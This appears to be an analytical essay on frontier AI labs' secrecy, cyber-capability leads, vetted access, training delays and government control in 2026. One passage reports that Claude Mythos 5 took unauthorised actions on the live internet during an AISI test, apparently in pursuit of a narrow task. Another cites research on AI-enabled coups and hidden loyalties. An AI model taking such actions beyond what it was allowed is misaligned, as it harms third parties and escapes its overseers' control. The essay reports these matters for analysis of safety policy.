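The model had greatly shortened the search for flaws, but most of W in the condition L > W was now human work after the search. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and said it would put more of its effort into repairs, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, far more than any lab could admit one at a time.

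### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI had one within weeks. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in at a company in two of ten attempts, though the network had no active defences.

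AISI thinks that hacking skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a rival can gain hacking skill just by building a model that is better at programming, without stealing anything or aiming for that skill.

Some outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview itself even sooner. They first got in through a supplier on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Early accounts said they had guessed the model's web address. Fortune (2026) reports that they based the guess on what hackers had learned about Anthropic's practices from Mercor, the data supplier. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

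| Who had comparable ability | By when | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The group that got in through a supplier | 7 April | None |
| Customers of GPT-5.5, subject to OpenAI's safeguards | 30 April | 23 days at most |
| Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 | October | About six months |

The last row is approximate. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which would be close to Mythos Preview. This row probably matters most for ordinary criminals, because nobody can monitor or cut off a model that runs on an attacker's own computers.

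By late October, defenders were under strain. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a "Black October" of critical flaws, including one in the software platform GitLab. Lambert thinks AI's hacking risks began to materialise then, but also takes the long hours of emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. Nobody knows how much worse October would have been without Project Glasswing, but attackers could no longer exploit the flaws that its partners had fixed in the spring, at least against users who had installed the updates.

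### HAWK, a warning that came early enough

HAWK was a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. At half strength, a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take only 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing.

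HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so it didn't need to be replaced, and W was about a day. Old standards take much longer to remove. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a widely used hash function, was weaker than it should be, but the main web browsers accepted certificates that relied on it until 2017.

The HAWK result therefore supports using a lead to examine systems before people depend on them. Someone else might also have found the same attack, since the cost was well within the budget of an OC3 operation. An intelligence agency that found the weakness first could have kept quiet until banks and governments adopted HAWK.

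### Vetted users

OpenAI has relied more on checking users than on choosing a few partners. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives more help with defensive work to people who verify their identity and to security teams enrolled by their companies. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests and is available to users who pass further checks. Anthropic has a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, for security professionals whose legitimate work its filters would otherwise block.

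Vetting applicants gives many more defenders access than a partnership does, but it also lets in more attackers. If 100,000 people apply, 1% of them are attackers, and the checks stop 95% of those, 50 attackers get in. The lab can watch what they do and close their accounts, which it couldn't do if they had stolen the weights. The risk may be worth taking to reach thousands of hospitals and small companies if rivals will soon sell the same skill anyway, but it wouldn't be if one attacker could use the skill to kill many people.

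### Spending the lead on protection

Security can keep a capability from others, but it can't make a lab use the time this gains for safety. In November 2026, Anthropic chose to give up some speed. Amodei delayed the pretraining (main training run) of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company also limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests.

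*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it matters much less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model estimates a median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which the group suspects is slightly too low.

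The estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff and agents can spend the six weeks finding better methods to use in the January run. Two to three days is about 6% of six weeks, so the forecast implies that Anthropic will make up nearly all of the lost time. Amodei expects the continuing research to make up "some (but far from all)" of it.

The forecast measures how much the delay slows AI down, but that was not the delay's main purpose. Nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet, so the security team gets six more weeks before it has to protect them. Whether that is enough depends on what the team finishes by January, and Amodei says the delay could get longer.

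Anthropic's other experiment could slow progress more. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, which are very uncertain and assume that the waits continue throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

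| Wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The delays add up because each new model starts work on its successor late. The lab still has its older models during the wait, so it loses only the extra help the new one would have given.

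The two-week wait is also a form of differential use inside the lab, because it covers only capabilities research and safety researchers could use the new model from the first day. If a tenth of Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents spent the two weeks on safety, they would do 42,000 agent-days of work before the model helped to build anything stronger. People would then have to check the results. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

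Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the company's plans.

### How labs divide their AI labour

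No lab has published a full account of how much of its AI labour goes to safety. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, agents that staff worked with interactively at Anthropic put in six hours for every hour that employees worked, but they don't separate safety work from capabilities work. The closest figures come from a sample week in July, when safety took 12% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI-run research and 6% of what it used for AI research overall. In that week at least, safety took a larger share of AI-run research than of the rest.

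At those figures, Anthropic could double the safety share of its AI-run research to 24% by cutting the rest from 88% to 76%, a reduction of about a seventh. That sacrifice would be modest for a lab with a comfortable lead but hard to accept for one that is weeks ahead.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a lab's promise to reserve a share of its computing power for a particular use is weak unless someone outside can check it. In July 2023 the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the team never got close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more. By then the company had disbanded the team.

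### Secrecy hides danger from people who could find it

If a lab keeps a model secret, outside researchers can't test it and regulators can't ask about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a secret project would leave the hardest safety questions to a small group with little outside criticism. Suppose each expert who reads a safety argument has a 2% chance of noticing a fatal mistake. If the experts work independently, 20 insiders have a 33% chance of catching it, and 300 experts have a 99.8% chance. Insiders who share an employer and its assumptions would probably do worse than 33%.

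Outside testers have already found behaviour worth knowing about. According to Anthropic, AISI reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic had removed the model's safeguards against hacking for the test, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access, so the incident doesn't show what an ordinary customer would see. But Anthropic concluded that this and earlier incidents reflected a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

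Defenders of secrecy reply that a lab can bring in a few trusted testers without publishing how it trains its models. This answers only part of the objection, because a lab that picks its own testers may avoid the harshest ones, and a handful of people can't replace a whole field.

### Secrecy concentrates power

If only one organisation has a capability, its leaders gain power over everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that do the same work might not refuse. The paper names exclusive access to powerful AI as one of three main risks, along with AI systems openly loyal to one leader and systems with hidden loyalties. Compartments make exclusive access more likely because they reduce the number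 of people who know what the lab can do.

Wide release would spread the capability's power, including to criminals and hostile states. A better answer is to keep the capability inside the lab under controls that bind even the chief executive, as Anthropic recommends for the industry. Someone outside the lab also has to check those controls, because an executive in charge of the whole security team could tell it to ignore violations.

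### Secrecy makes it harder to speak up

In September 2026, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit the industry. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports the researcher's claim that people building advanced AI privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One person's account doesn't show how common the belief is, but outsiders have few other ways to learn what staff think.

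Companies have also used confidentiality to protect their reputations. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them.

Strict compartments can also prevent staff who see only one part of a project from realising that the whole is dangerous, or from proving it. Legal protection for whistleblowers doesn't solve this problem. The usual reply is that staff should take their worries to a regulator with the right to see secret material, but the regulator then needs enough access to put the parts together.

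### Secrecy can provoke rivals

Researchers can reveal a secret when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union build one too. If a lab's researchers suddenly stop publishing on a promising method, rivals can draw a similar conclusion.

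A rival that can't see what a lab has may also assume the worst. Even open calls for restraint meet suspicion. When Anthropic called on the world's leading labs in June 2026 to slow or pause their most advanced work, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

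Openness can also provoke rivals, who learn what to aim for from every announcement of a new capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's efforts to stay at the front push others to race, regardless of what it says about safety. Secrecy about methods seems less provocative than secrecy about intentions. A rival has less reason to panic if it knows roughly what a lab's models can do and what rules govern their use.

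### Disclosing risks while protecting methods

Several proposals try to separate what the public needs to know from what a competitor could use. In an October 2024 article for *Time*, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy researcher who disagrees with him about much else, asked labs to disclose dangerous capabilities soon after finding them, even in unreleased models. They also asked labs to protect whistleblowers and to publish the goals they train models to follow and their arguments that the models are safe. Labs could do all of this without disclosing their training recipes. The table shows how a lab might divide its information this way.

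| Information | Who could see it | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|---|
| What the best internal model can do | The public | Knowledge that the ability is possible |
| The share of research that AI does, and the computing power for safety | The public | Little |
| The full argument that a model is safe | Outside reviewers, with a public summary | Some clues about methods |
| Details of a software flaw | Its maker first, the public after the repair | A ready-made attack, if it leaks early |
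| Training methods | Cleared staff and a few evaluators | The methods themselves |

The approach in the first row has a drawback, as the release of o1 showed. A lab could reduce it by telling a regulator at once and the public a few months later, but outside researchers would then lose those months.

For the more sensitive rows, Amodei favours embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has begun working with some. They could check whether a delay is real or how much AI labour goes to safety, without publishing any insights. As insiders, they would also be a security risk. If the same ten people inspected five competing labs, spies could target any of them, and an honest evaluator could accidentally carry ideas from one lab to another. Separate teams for each lab would reduce the damage from one leak but make it harder to compare the labs.

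Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that monitoring without penalties changes little. Amodei compared Anthropic's outside monitors to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that the government backs bank supervisors with the threat of serious penalties. Evaluators who find that a lab has broken its promises can publish a complaint, if their contract allows it.

### Bringing in the government

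A government could impose those penalties and also help with a problem that no lab can solve alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a game where all would be better off slowing down together, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. Amodei signed the letter, and his November essay proposed that the government should be able to block both public releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk.

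Lifland supports that power but doubts that slowing US labs would be enough. He thinks aligning superhuman AI with high confidence requires many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right about W, security cannot make L long enough, and only an agreement with China could. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Much of the disagreement is therefore about W.

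Government control also has dangers. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls. A similar order against Project Glasswing would have cut off many of the overseas defenders the project had just admitted.

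A government may also want a dangerous capability for itself. The US National Security Agency reportedly used EternalBlue, an attack on a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. It warned the company only after it feared that someone had stolen its tools, and Microsoft released a repair in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the attack a month later. In May, 59 days after the repair came out, the WannaCry malware used the attack to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The agency had kept its lead for years but used that time for spying, and two months was too short for many users to install the repair.
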